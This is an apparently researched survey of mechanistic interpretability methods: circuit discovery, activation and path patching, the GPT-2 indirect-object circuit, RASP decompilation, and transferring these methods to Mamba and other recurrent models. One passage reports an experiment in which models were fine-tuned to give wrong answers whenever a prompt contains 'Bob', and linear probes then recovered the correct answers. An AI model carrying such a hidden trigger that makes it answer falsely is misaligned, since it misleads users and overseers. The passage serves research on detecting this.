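This evidence supports a common template at the level of what neurons respond to. The Clock and the Pizza still carry out that template in different ways and make confident predictions on different inputs. McCracken and colleagues compare them to implementations of one search algorithm with different data structures. The template may also cover some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside, since a network can have wave-like neurons without clean circles in its embedding. The extension to all groups remains a conjecture because McCracken and colleagues tested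 only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' work for reshuffles.

They also found that plain networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned every possible frequency, while adding an embedding or another layer cut the number to a handful. They do not know why. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) addresses the related question of how such features arise during training, and attributes them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism in which the random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage.

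*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks trained on modular addition, like transformers, use waves of a few frequencies. Other arithmetic tasks are harder to analyse because some have no neat formula to look for. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) therefore uses summary measures instead of trying to recover a full algorithm. In modular addition, a few frequencies dominate the weights, while in multiplication the weights often favour either sines or cosines.

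### Turning transformers back into programs

All these analyses began with a researcher noticing a pattern. A more systematic approach is to translate a transformer into RASP, the programming language for transformers that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021. A RASP program starts with the tokens and their positions. A "select" operation chooses which positions to read and "aggregate" combines information from them; together they correspond to attention. Other operations work on each position separately and correspond to MLP layers.

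The induction head makes a short program in this style:

```
previous = aggregate(select(k == q - 1), token)
next     = aggregate(select(previous[k] == token[q]), token)
output   = next
```

Here q is the position that reads and k is a position it can read. The first line stores the previous token at each position. The second finds the position whose stored token matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

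Turning a program into a transformer is easier than the reverse. A compiler called Tracr does it automatically, and researchers use the compiled models to test interpretability methods. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled transformers often have more layers than they need, and that each head makes all-or-nothing choices about where to attend. Methods that work on them may therefore not work on ordinary trained models. Some researchers instead restrict a transformer during training so that its weights always correspond to a valid program, which produces a readable model but doesn't explain an existing one. Work on such variants continued in 2025 and 2026.

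Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate ordinarily trained transformers into programs. The first of their method's two stages resembles the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues and creates a separate variable for each route that information can take. It turns every attention head into select and aggregate operations, and every MLP layer into a function applied at each position. The resulting program reproduces the transformer exactly if the network's rescaling steps behave like fixed linear operations.

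For finding the most frequent character in a string, the program had 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model. The second stage removes every part that doesn't affect the output and tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple operations from a library, such as "the same token" or "the previous position". This reduced both programs to three lines, which count how often each character occurs and output the most common one.

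Huang and colleagues counted a translation as successful if the simplified program agreed with the transformer on at least 90% of test inputs, where agreement meant making the same prediction at every position that counted during training. They trained on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested on strings of up to 150:

| Kind of task | Model works on longer strings | Model fails on longer strings |
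|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting | 8 of 8 translated | 0 of 3 translated |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 translated | 0 of 3 translated |

For copying a string without repeated tokens, the method recovered the induction program above, with extra rules for starting and stopping, without a researcher having to suggest it. The sorting program attends to the smallest number larger than the current one. For brackets nested at most four deep, the program compares the proportions of opening and closing brackets so far and allows the string to end only when they are equal.

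A one-line program can describe copying for strings of any length, whereas a circuit would need a connection from every position where the relevant token might occur and would apply to strings of only one length. The results also support an existing conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs.

Some of the translations still need human interpretation. In the sorting program, one MLP function had no match in the library, and the researchers worked out from sample inputs that it picks the strongest candidate, or ends the list if there is none. Models trained on similar tasks can yield different programs. For brackets nested two or twelve deep, the method found more complicated variants that weight opening and closing brackets unequally. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, it found one program that uses an MLP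 layer to combine three neighbouring tokens and another that uses only attention.

A failed translation is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues argue that models that fail on longer strings probably have no short program. But the method can also fail for technical reasons, as it did for brackets nested three deep, where linear steps could not replace the rescaling steps. A program can also pass the 90% threshold while disagreeing with the model on one input in ten, and those inputs may be the ones that reveal a shortcut like the leaky parity counter's.

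Researchers have so far applied the method only to small transformers trained on one task each. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position* that RASP describes what one could build in minimal settings and could not yet explain real-world generative models. Huang and colleagues also doubt that a whole language model could be expressed as a short program, because its training data is so varied. They think language models are more likely to contain short programs for particular tasks, since induction heads occur in them too.

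## Locating the parts of a language model that produce one behaviour

To find a short program for one task inside a language model, a researcher first has to find the attention heads and MLP layers that carry out the task, among hundreds or thousands that mostly do something else. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object.

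### From a behaviour to a list of components

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a workflow that several such studies share. In slightly more detail, it goes like this:

1. Choose a behaviour and a score for it. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.
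2. Write pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted, that differ in one respect and have the same number of tokens.
3. Run the model on both prompts. Then rerun one of them with a single component's activation copied from the other, and see how the score changes. Repeat for every component.
4. Use path patching, described below, to find which components feed which others.
5. Work out what each remaining component does from what it reads and what it writes.

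The choice of prompts decides what patching can find, because a component that responds identically to both prompts has no effect when patched. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several corruptions of the name task. For the clean prompt "Mary and John … John", three of them look like this:

| Corrupted prompt | What differs | What patching can locate |
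|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the answer, and where it stands | Components that track the answer's identity or position |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer | Components that track its identity |
| Anna and Tom … Ben | No name repeats | Everything the task relies on |

None of these pairs would reveal the components that make the model expect a name at all.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measure the result with a normalised effect, which is the restored share from earlier with logit differences (LD) in it:

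patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, the clean prompts had a logit difference of 3.55. The corrupted prompts swapped the roles of the two names, so their logit difference, measured the same way, should be about −3.55. Copying the outputs of four heads from the corrupted runs into the clean runs lowered the difference to −3.16. The effect is (−3.16 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 0.05, which means 5% of the clean behaviour survived.

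Patching activations from a corrupted run into a clean run is called noising, and it tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising patches clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a late component needs correct signals from two earlier components, A and B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If the late component needs just one correct signal, denoising either A or B restores the behaviour, while noising only one of them doesn't break it.

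Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability because components add to logits. Adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. But the logit difference can also mislead. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model can look like a partial restoration. Researchers can detect this by checking each answer's logit separately.

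Corrupting a prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings is more likely to give misleading results than swapping words. Zhang and Nanda found that noise made one head in GPT-2 small appear to harm performance on the name task, although earlier evidence showed that it helps. The noise had largely destroyed the head's normal attention pattern.

### Following the connections

Patching a head also changes every later component that reads its output. Path patching isolates the direct connection between a sender and a receiver:

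1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Rerun the clean prompt with every head frozen at its clean output, except the sender, which gets its corrupted output. MLP layers recompute as usual. Record the input that now reaches the receiver.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, giving the receiver the recorded input and letting everything after it respond.

Freezing the other heads blocks influence through them, so if the logit difference still falls, the sender affects the receiver directly. This extra step can be necessary. When Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads one at a time, using prompts with swapped names and measuring the logit difference, they detected only one of the three heads that Wang and colleagues had found copying the answer to the output.

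### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, replacing activations with corrupted ones from sentences with three unrelated names. Three heads near the end of the model had a large positive effect on the logit difference through their direct paths to the output. At the last word, "to", these name mover heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers passed name tokens through each head's output-value matrix and checked whether the same name appeared among the five highest logits. This happened in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

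The next step was to find out why these heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". Path patching into their queries pointed to four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject), which are the four heads in the numerical example above. Tracing those back in turn led to heads that detect the repeated name. The whole circuit has 26 heads:

| Class | Heads | Where they act and what they read | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
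| Previous-token | 2 | At "went", read the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", read the first | Signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", read "went" | Provide the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At "to", read the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At "to", read "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
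| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", read "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | At "to", read various names | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The counts include one duplicate-token head and two induction heads whose attention is less sharply focused. Ignoring the negative and backup heads, the algorithm is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

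The S-inhibition heads pass on both which name to avoid and which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences where only one was reversed. Reversing the name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position lowered it to −0.99, so position matters more. The position seems to be relative, because patching from sentences with extra words at the start changed nothing as long as the two mentions of "John" stayed the same distance apart.

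Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate. Wang and colleagues selected eight of these as backup name movers. In normal operation, four of the eight already resemble weak name movers, two copy both names equally, and two favour the subject. One negative name mover also began to help. The researchers suspect that the cause is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this. Such compensation can hide a head's importance in a single ablation, but usually not completely. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which it recovered about 70% of a removed component's effect, which would still leave about 30% visible.

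If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave an error rate of 0.4%.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) the same average for the circuit C, run in this way. They proposed three criteria.

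Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's 3.56.

A circuit is complete if it and the full model still perform similarly after both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit C, the difference from the model M, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|, should be small. A faithful circuit can fail this test. If a model contains two identical circuits that can each do the task, either one alone is perfectly faithful, but removing all its heads leaves that circuit empty while the model still works using the other. There are too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst case found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and most of the subsets with large differences mix heads from several classes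 in ways nobody has explained.

Minimality requires that, for every head v, there is a set K of other heads such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score substantially. Every head met this requirement, though removing some of them changed the score by only about 1% of the original score.

Leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three less focused heads halved the number of heads in the circuit but left it about as faithful. Faithfulness alone could not have distinguished the two circuits, but tests with random subsets of heads readily showed that the smaller one was incomplete. The analysis also reveals little about MLP layers. Removing any one of them except the first left performance on the task mostly intact, but removing all of them after the first made the model fail.

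### Comparing years and answering multiple-choice questions

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies how GPT-2 completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The total probability the model gives to years after the start year is 81.7 percentage points higher than the total for earlier years. The researchers made corrupted prompts by replacing the start year's last two digits with 01. Path patching showed that attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the last four MLP layers raise the logits of later years. This circuit of heads and MLP layers alone kept 89.5% of the original difference. Corrupting the circuit and leaving the rest of the model clean reduced the difference to −36.6 points.

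It is still unclear how the MLP layers make the comparison. No single neuron in the layer that Hanna and colleagues examined does it, though the ten most important ones together roughly do. The years lie in order along a curve in the activations, which could support the comparison, but removing the dimensions that contain the curve hardly affected performance. The circuit also activates when it shouldn't. If a sentence gives the year a war ended and the model has to fill in the year it started, the model still predicts a later year.

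In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, which the 7-billion-parameter version cannot do. Because the logits are a sum of contributions from the model's components, one run per prompt was enough to measure every component's direct effect. Together, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. Patching these 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance on the chosen topics.

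Some of these heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the varying part of these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without loss, and guessed that the dimensions encode "the nth item in a list". Their guess held when they changed the punctuation between answers. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although the model did poorly with those labels. They had managed to find the heads at this scale, but their description covered only part of what the heads do.

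### Automating the search

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, or direct connections from one component to another, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Conmy and colleagues' method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), tests these edges one by one, working backwards from the output. It replaces the activation on an edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, then measures how far the output probabilities move from the full model's using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the divergence grows by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. On the greater-than task it kept 68 edges, all of which Hanna and colleagues had already found by hand.

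ACDC has to run the model for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects at once with calculus. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives each edge the score

(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

where e is the activation on the edge, L is the task score, and the gradient comes from the clean run. For each pair of prompts this takes two forward passes, meaning ordinary runs of the model, and one backward pass to compute the gradients. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

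The estimate assumes that L changes linearly, which is often wrong. Suppose the logit difference is 4 tanh(e), with e = 3 in the clean run and e = 0 in the corrupted one. Patching the edge lowers the logit difference by 3.98. But the slope at e = 3 is only 0.04, so EAP predicts a fall of 0.12. EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) averages the slope at several points between the two runs. With five evenly spaced points, the average is 1.33, which gives the correct fall of 3.98. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes EAP-IG as an extension meant to make the resulting circuits more faithful.

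Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the real patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. On average, EAP still recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did. They recommend using EAP to discard most edges and ACDC to refine the rest. EAP also needs a metric such as the logit difference, because the KL divergence from the full model is at its minimum in the clean run and so has zero gradient there.

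Edge pruning treats the search as an optimisation problem. Every edge gets an adjustable number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its clean and corrupted activations. Gradient descent tunes all the numbers together to keep the output close to the full model's while switching off as many edges as possible. Rounding the numbers to 0 or 1 then gives the circuit.

All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train one pruning policy on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG first selects 3,000 edges. At each step, the policy then cuts between 1 and 30 of them, cuts all of one component's remaining outgoing edges, or stops. Training rewards the policy for removing edges and penalises it if faithfulness drops below a target. With its weights frozen, the policy also found circuits for seven behaviours it had not trained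 on, though not all were faithful. A short period of extra training improved most of them.

### Cost and quality

Khadka compared three of the methods on ten behaviours. The table gives the number of edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9 on six of the behaviours, using the better of two scoring rules for EAP-IG. Faithfulness here is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the KL divergence with every edge cut.

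| Behaviour | ACDC | ACDC's forward passes | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 4,155 | 100 | 390 |
| Indirect object | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Python documentation | 502 | 19,940 | 2,000 | 725 (reached 0.89) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | not reached with 3,000 | 290 |
| Country's capital | not reached (best 0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 | 650 (reached 0.89) |

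ACDC found the smallest circuits on nine of the ten behaviours. EAP-IG needs almost no computation once it has its scores, and it does well when a few edges produce most of the behaviour. MechRL used about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, but training the policy took about 600,000, and adapting it to each new behaviour took about 40,000 more. Khadka does not claim that MechRL saves computation overall. The result shows that a pruning procedure can transfer between behaviours, but ACDC is still the better choice for finding one circuit in a small model, or EAP-IG if computation is scarce.

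The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), compares methods across many circuit sizes. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, with 1 meaning that it matches the full model, the benchmark's two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0. The two metrics can rank methods differently because a circuit that leaves out components like the negative name movers can outperform the full model. Suppose methods A and B both have f = 0.5 up to half the edges, and beyond that A has f = 1.2 and B has f = 1. A then has the better CPR (0.85 against 0.75), but B has the better CMD (0.25 against 0.35). According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR is suited to finding the components that make a model perform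 well, and CMD to explaining its whole algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method can get a worse CMD for correctly identifying harmful components, since including them lowers f.

In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* named EAP and a version of EAP-IG that interpolates between the two inputs as the benchmark's two best attribution methods. It also tested a replacement for their gradients on Llama 3.1, a Meta model much larger than GPT-2 small. Such rankings of methods depend on faithfulness being a good guide to circuit quality, but Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the worse of two equally large circuits had the higher faithfulness score in 13% to 24% of comparisons.

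These searches all return a list of components and connections, without a description of what they do. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls this the major downside of automated methods. Researchers, and more recently AI agents, have to work out the description through further experiments, and the obvious guess can be wrong. In the name task, for example, a search would return the induction heads. Wang and colleagues found that the induction and duplicate-token heads together pass the position of the first "John" to the S-inhibition heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with that position reversed had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, compared with less than 8% when the name changed but the position stayed the same. Someone who knew induction heads from two-layer models might have assumed instead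 that they raise the logit of "went", the word that followed "John" the first time.

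## Applying transformer methods to recurrent language models such as Mamba

Researchers developed patching, circuit discovery and most related methods on transformers. Mamba is a recurrent language model, but its layers add their outputs to a residual stream, as a transformer's do, so analysts can apply many of these methods with little change. The methods are harder to apply inside a layer, because Mamba's layers have no attention heads or separate MLPs.

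### What there is to patch in a Mamba layer

At each position, a Mamba layer goes through four steps:

1. It projects the residual stream to a longer vector, with one number per channel. A short convolution mixes each number with its values at the three previous positions, and a nonlinear function follows.
2. It updates the hidden state. Each channel has its own state vector, with hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ and output yₜ = Cₜ hₜ, plus a small direct term from xₜ. Here xₜ is the channel's number after step 1. The current input determines Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ, and Aₜ contains decay factors between 0 and 1.
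3. It multiplies the output by a gate, which depends only on the residual stream at the current position.
4. An output matrix writes the result back to the residual stream.

Information can move between positions by two routes, the convolution and the hidden state. This changes what an analyst can intervene on:

| In a transformer | Closest counterpart in Mamba | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one position | The same | Nothing |
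| Output of an attention head | Output of the state update | It combines many channels, which the original Mamba does not group into heads |
| One attention weight | One entry of a "hidden attention" matrix | Removing it doesn't fully block the token |
| MLP layer | The gate and the output matrix | Neither has the MLP's role to itself |
| None | Hidden state after a given token | Replacing it replaces the layer's whole memory of the text so far |
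| None | One slice of the convolution | It moves information by a fixed number of positions |

The hidden attention in the third row comes from Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*. They wrote out each output as a sum over past inputs and read the factor on each input as an attention weight:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ (Aᵢ Aᵢ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼ

Cᵢ acts like a query and Bⱼ like a key, but ordinary attention has no counterpart to the decay factors between them. Suppose the state is a single number, with B₁ = B₂ = 1, A₂ = 0.9, A₃ = 0.5 and C₃ = 2. At position 3, the first input has weight 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9 and the second has weight 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the third token sets A₃ to 0.01 instead, both weights fall to about 0.02, and later tokens cannot restore the lost information.

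Mamba's implicit attention matrices are computed without a softmax, so their weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. Ali and colleagues estimate that a Mamba layer has about 100N times as many of these matrices as a transformer layer, where N is the length of each state vector. They averaged the matrices over channels to make heatmaps of which inputs mattered.

The formula is exact for the inputs to the state update, but those inputs already mix neighbouring tokens. In a transformer, a researcher can block information flow from one position to another by setting a single attention score to minus infinity. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried the equivalent by subtracting one position's contribution from a later output. Information about the removed token could often still reach that output, because the convolution had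 copied it into the next three positions. The nonlinear function after the convolution makes it hard to calculate how much to subtract from those positions. They instead replaced the token's input to the layer with an average, which blocks its path to every later position rather than only the chosen one.

### Steering and reading the residual stream

Methods that use only the residual stream transfer most easily. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three of them on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent language model.

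The first method was the tuned lens, which extends the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix at an earlier layer to see which next token the model would predict if it stopped there. The tuned lens adds a trained linear correction for each layer. In three sizes of Mamba and one RWKV model, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.

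The second method steers a model by adding a vector to its residual stream. The vector is the average difference in activations between answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer trained on the same data. It had little or no effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model.

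Paulo and colleagues also steered the models through their hidden state, which transformers lack. This worked too, but combining it with ordinary steering added only slightly to the effect, perhaps because changing the residual stream already changes the state. Adding to the state once, just before the response, made RWKV write a story about dogs in French. They had expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer than transformers, but the measured effects don't support that.

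For the third test, they fine-tuned models to give wrong answers whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They trained linear probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" instead, then used the probes to find the correct answers to hard "Bob" questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, logistic-regression probes averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. Scores varied widely across the eleven tasks. The Mamba probes scored 0.97 on one task and no better than chance on two.

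### Finding and editing facts

Sen Sharma and colleagues compared how Mamba and Pythia, a transformer of the same size (2.8 billion parameters), recall facts. They patched activations from prompts like "Michael Jordan professionally played" into runs where the subject was Pelé. Across 400 facts, patching Mamba had the most effect at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Transformers show the same pattern.

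Mamba matches transformers less closely inside the layers. In transformers, MLP outputs matter mainly at the subject and attention outputs mainly at the end of the prompt. Mamba's state-update outputs resemble attention outputs in this respect, but no Mamba component matters strongly only at the subject, as the MLPs do.

This makes it unclear which weights to edit. ROME, a method for changing one fact in a transformer, adjusts a matrix in an MLP layer so that, for example, the model completes "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". The researchers tried it on three matrices in every layer of Mamba, with 2,000 edits each, and checked whether each edit also worked on paraphrases and left facts about similar subjects unchanged. Edits to all three matrices worked over a range of early and middle layers. Edits to the gate's matrix, which seemed the natural substitute for an MLP,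 suddenly failed in some middle layers. The output matrix worked best. A researcher moving to a new architecture should therefore test several matrices instead of choosing one by analogy with transformers.

They also tested whether a single linear function could map the model's representation of a subject to the right answer. It recovered more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia, and did poorly in both models when a relation had many possible answers.

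### The name task again

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* applies circuit methods to the name task in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. The prompts have three names. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the prompt ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", so the answer is "Lucas". Two-name prompts had given misleading results because they were too easy.

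To find the layers that move information between tokens, the researchers corrupted the input to every layer's convolution, which also corrupts the hidden state after it. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 15 was also in every set of restored layers, while layer 0 was in only 18% of them.

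The researchers patched individual slices of layer 39's convolution and found that it shifts each name forward by one position, so the name enters the state at the following token. For each name, they averaged the input to the state update at that token. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the model's answer as intended more than 95% of the time. The averages were interchangeable among the first three names but much less so between those and the repeated names in the second sentence. The convolution covers too few tokens to detect a repeated name, so some earlier layer must mark the repeats.

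This is good evidence about where the names are and how layer 39 encodes them, but the account is much less complete than the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. The study doesn't explain how earlier layers mark the repeated names or how later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer. ACDC and edge attribution patching both ran on Mamba and produced sparse circuits.

### One behaviour, several mechanisms

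The same one-token shift appears when Mamba continues a repeated phrase. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used path patching on a 130-million-parameter Mamba. Corrupting the hidden state of layer 17 lowered the correct token's logit by 8 to 10 on average, whether the repeats were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Corrupting the state of any other layer did not lower it by much more than 2.

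Suppose the text contains "green tea with" and later "green". In a transformer, one head records "green" at the position of "tea", and an induction head in a later layer finds that record when "green" appears again. In Mamba, the convolution in layer 17 combines "green" and "tea" at the position of "with", and the same layer's state stores the pair until "green" appears again. Both models link neighbouring tokens and look up the link later, but in different components and at different positions. Neither this study nor the one on names explains why Mamba makes the link one token later than the transformer.

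Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, compared more architectures on associative recall. The model reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", then a repeated key such as "C", and must output its value, 3. They trained small models from scratch on 32 pairs per sequence. To locate the link between key and value, they corrupted the key in the relevant pair and restored the original activation entering the second layer at one position. The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for the widest models:

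| Architecture | Normal | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, a form of attention without softmax that can run as a recurrent update. Like standard attention, it stores the link between a key and its value at the value's position and looks it up in a later layer. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the first layer already moves the answer to the final key's position. Someone comparing only accuracy might have concluded that Based and Mamba work in similar ways.

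Patching whole layers hid part of Mamba's mechanism. When Arora and colleagues removed Mamba's convolution, or shortened it to cover only the current token, the model failed to learn the task. It learned the task when the convolution covered two tokens. Patching inside the layer confirmed that the convolution moves information about the key, but it moved that information to the value's position in only one trained model. On a harder task, where keys and values need not be adjacent, Mamba without convolutions learned a two-layer mechanism like a transformer's. Circuit analyses of Mamba should therefore treat the convolution and the state update as separate nodes.

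### Where recurrent models fall short at retrieval

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied much larger models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which recurrent models often do worse than transformers. They removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, stopping just before its score collapsed, and kept only one head in each of the last two remaining layers. This reduced model still scored 66%, but removing either head lowered its score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing.

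A gather head collects information about each answer option at the line break that ends it, and an aggregate head reads the line break of the correct option. The researchers also found these two steps in a Mamba and a Mamba-2 model, treating groups of channels or single channels as heads. Restricting these heads to the two reading patterns left the reduced models' scores unchanged. But the recurrent heads were less precise and also read from neighbouring tokens. Llama's reduced model needed one aggregate head to keep 98% of its score, while the Mamba model needed four to keep 86%.

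To measure how much this matters, researchers trained Mamba-2 layers to imitate Llama's layers one by one. The assembled model nearly matched Llama on tests of knowledge (64% against 69%) but not on MMLU (33% against 67%). Putting back Llama's original layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50%. Restoring just two heads in that layer had the same effect, so those two heads account for half of the MMLU gap.

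Bick and colleagues conclude that transformers and recurrent models retrieve in the same way, which seems to contradict Arora and colleagues. They attribute the disagreement to the models studied, since Arora and colleagues trained shallow networks on an artificial task. The two studies also describe retrieval at different levels of detail. All these models collect information at one token and read it from another, but the components and positions involved vary.

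### Similar features

Wang, Ge and colleagues also compared features across architectures. They trained sparse autoencoders on a small Pythia and a small Mamba, which share a tokenizer and training data, and ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most with it. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds. Individual neurons hardly matched. Results for RWKV were similar but slightly lower.

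The average overstates how much the models have in common. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, and complex features matched less well. Mamba also has twice as many layers as this Pythia, so each feature had twice as many candidates to match as in the comparison between seeds.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that transformers, linear recurrent networks, LSTMs and classical word embeddings all represent numbers with waves of period 2, 5 and 10. A wave of period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it could encode the last digit, which is the remainder after dividing by 10. But a linear classifier could read such remainders from only some of the models' representations. The researchers prove that the waves are necessary for this but not sufficient. Finding the same frequencies in two models is therefore weak evidence that both can use them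 in the same way.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) finds a difference of degree between transformers and simple recurrent networks. Its training data came from five independent hidden processes. A model can represent these processes separately in 10 dimensions, but representing every combination would take 136. Transformers and recurrent networks with 32 units used about 10 dimensions, while recurrent networks with 64 units used about 16.

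### Hybrid models

Zamba2-7B, a hybrid model with six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, performs the aggregate step in its attention layers. When Bick and colleagues disabled the reading step of nine attention heads, the model's MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its score on knowledge tests stayed at 70%.

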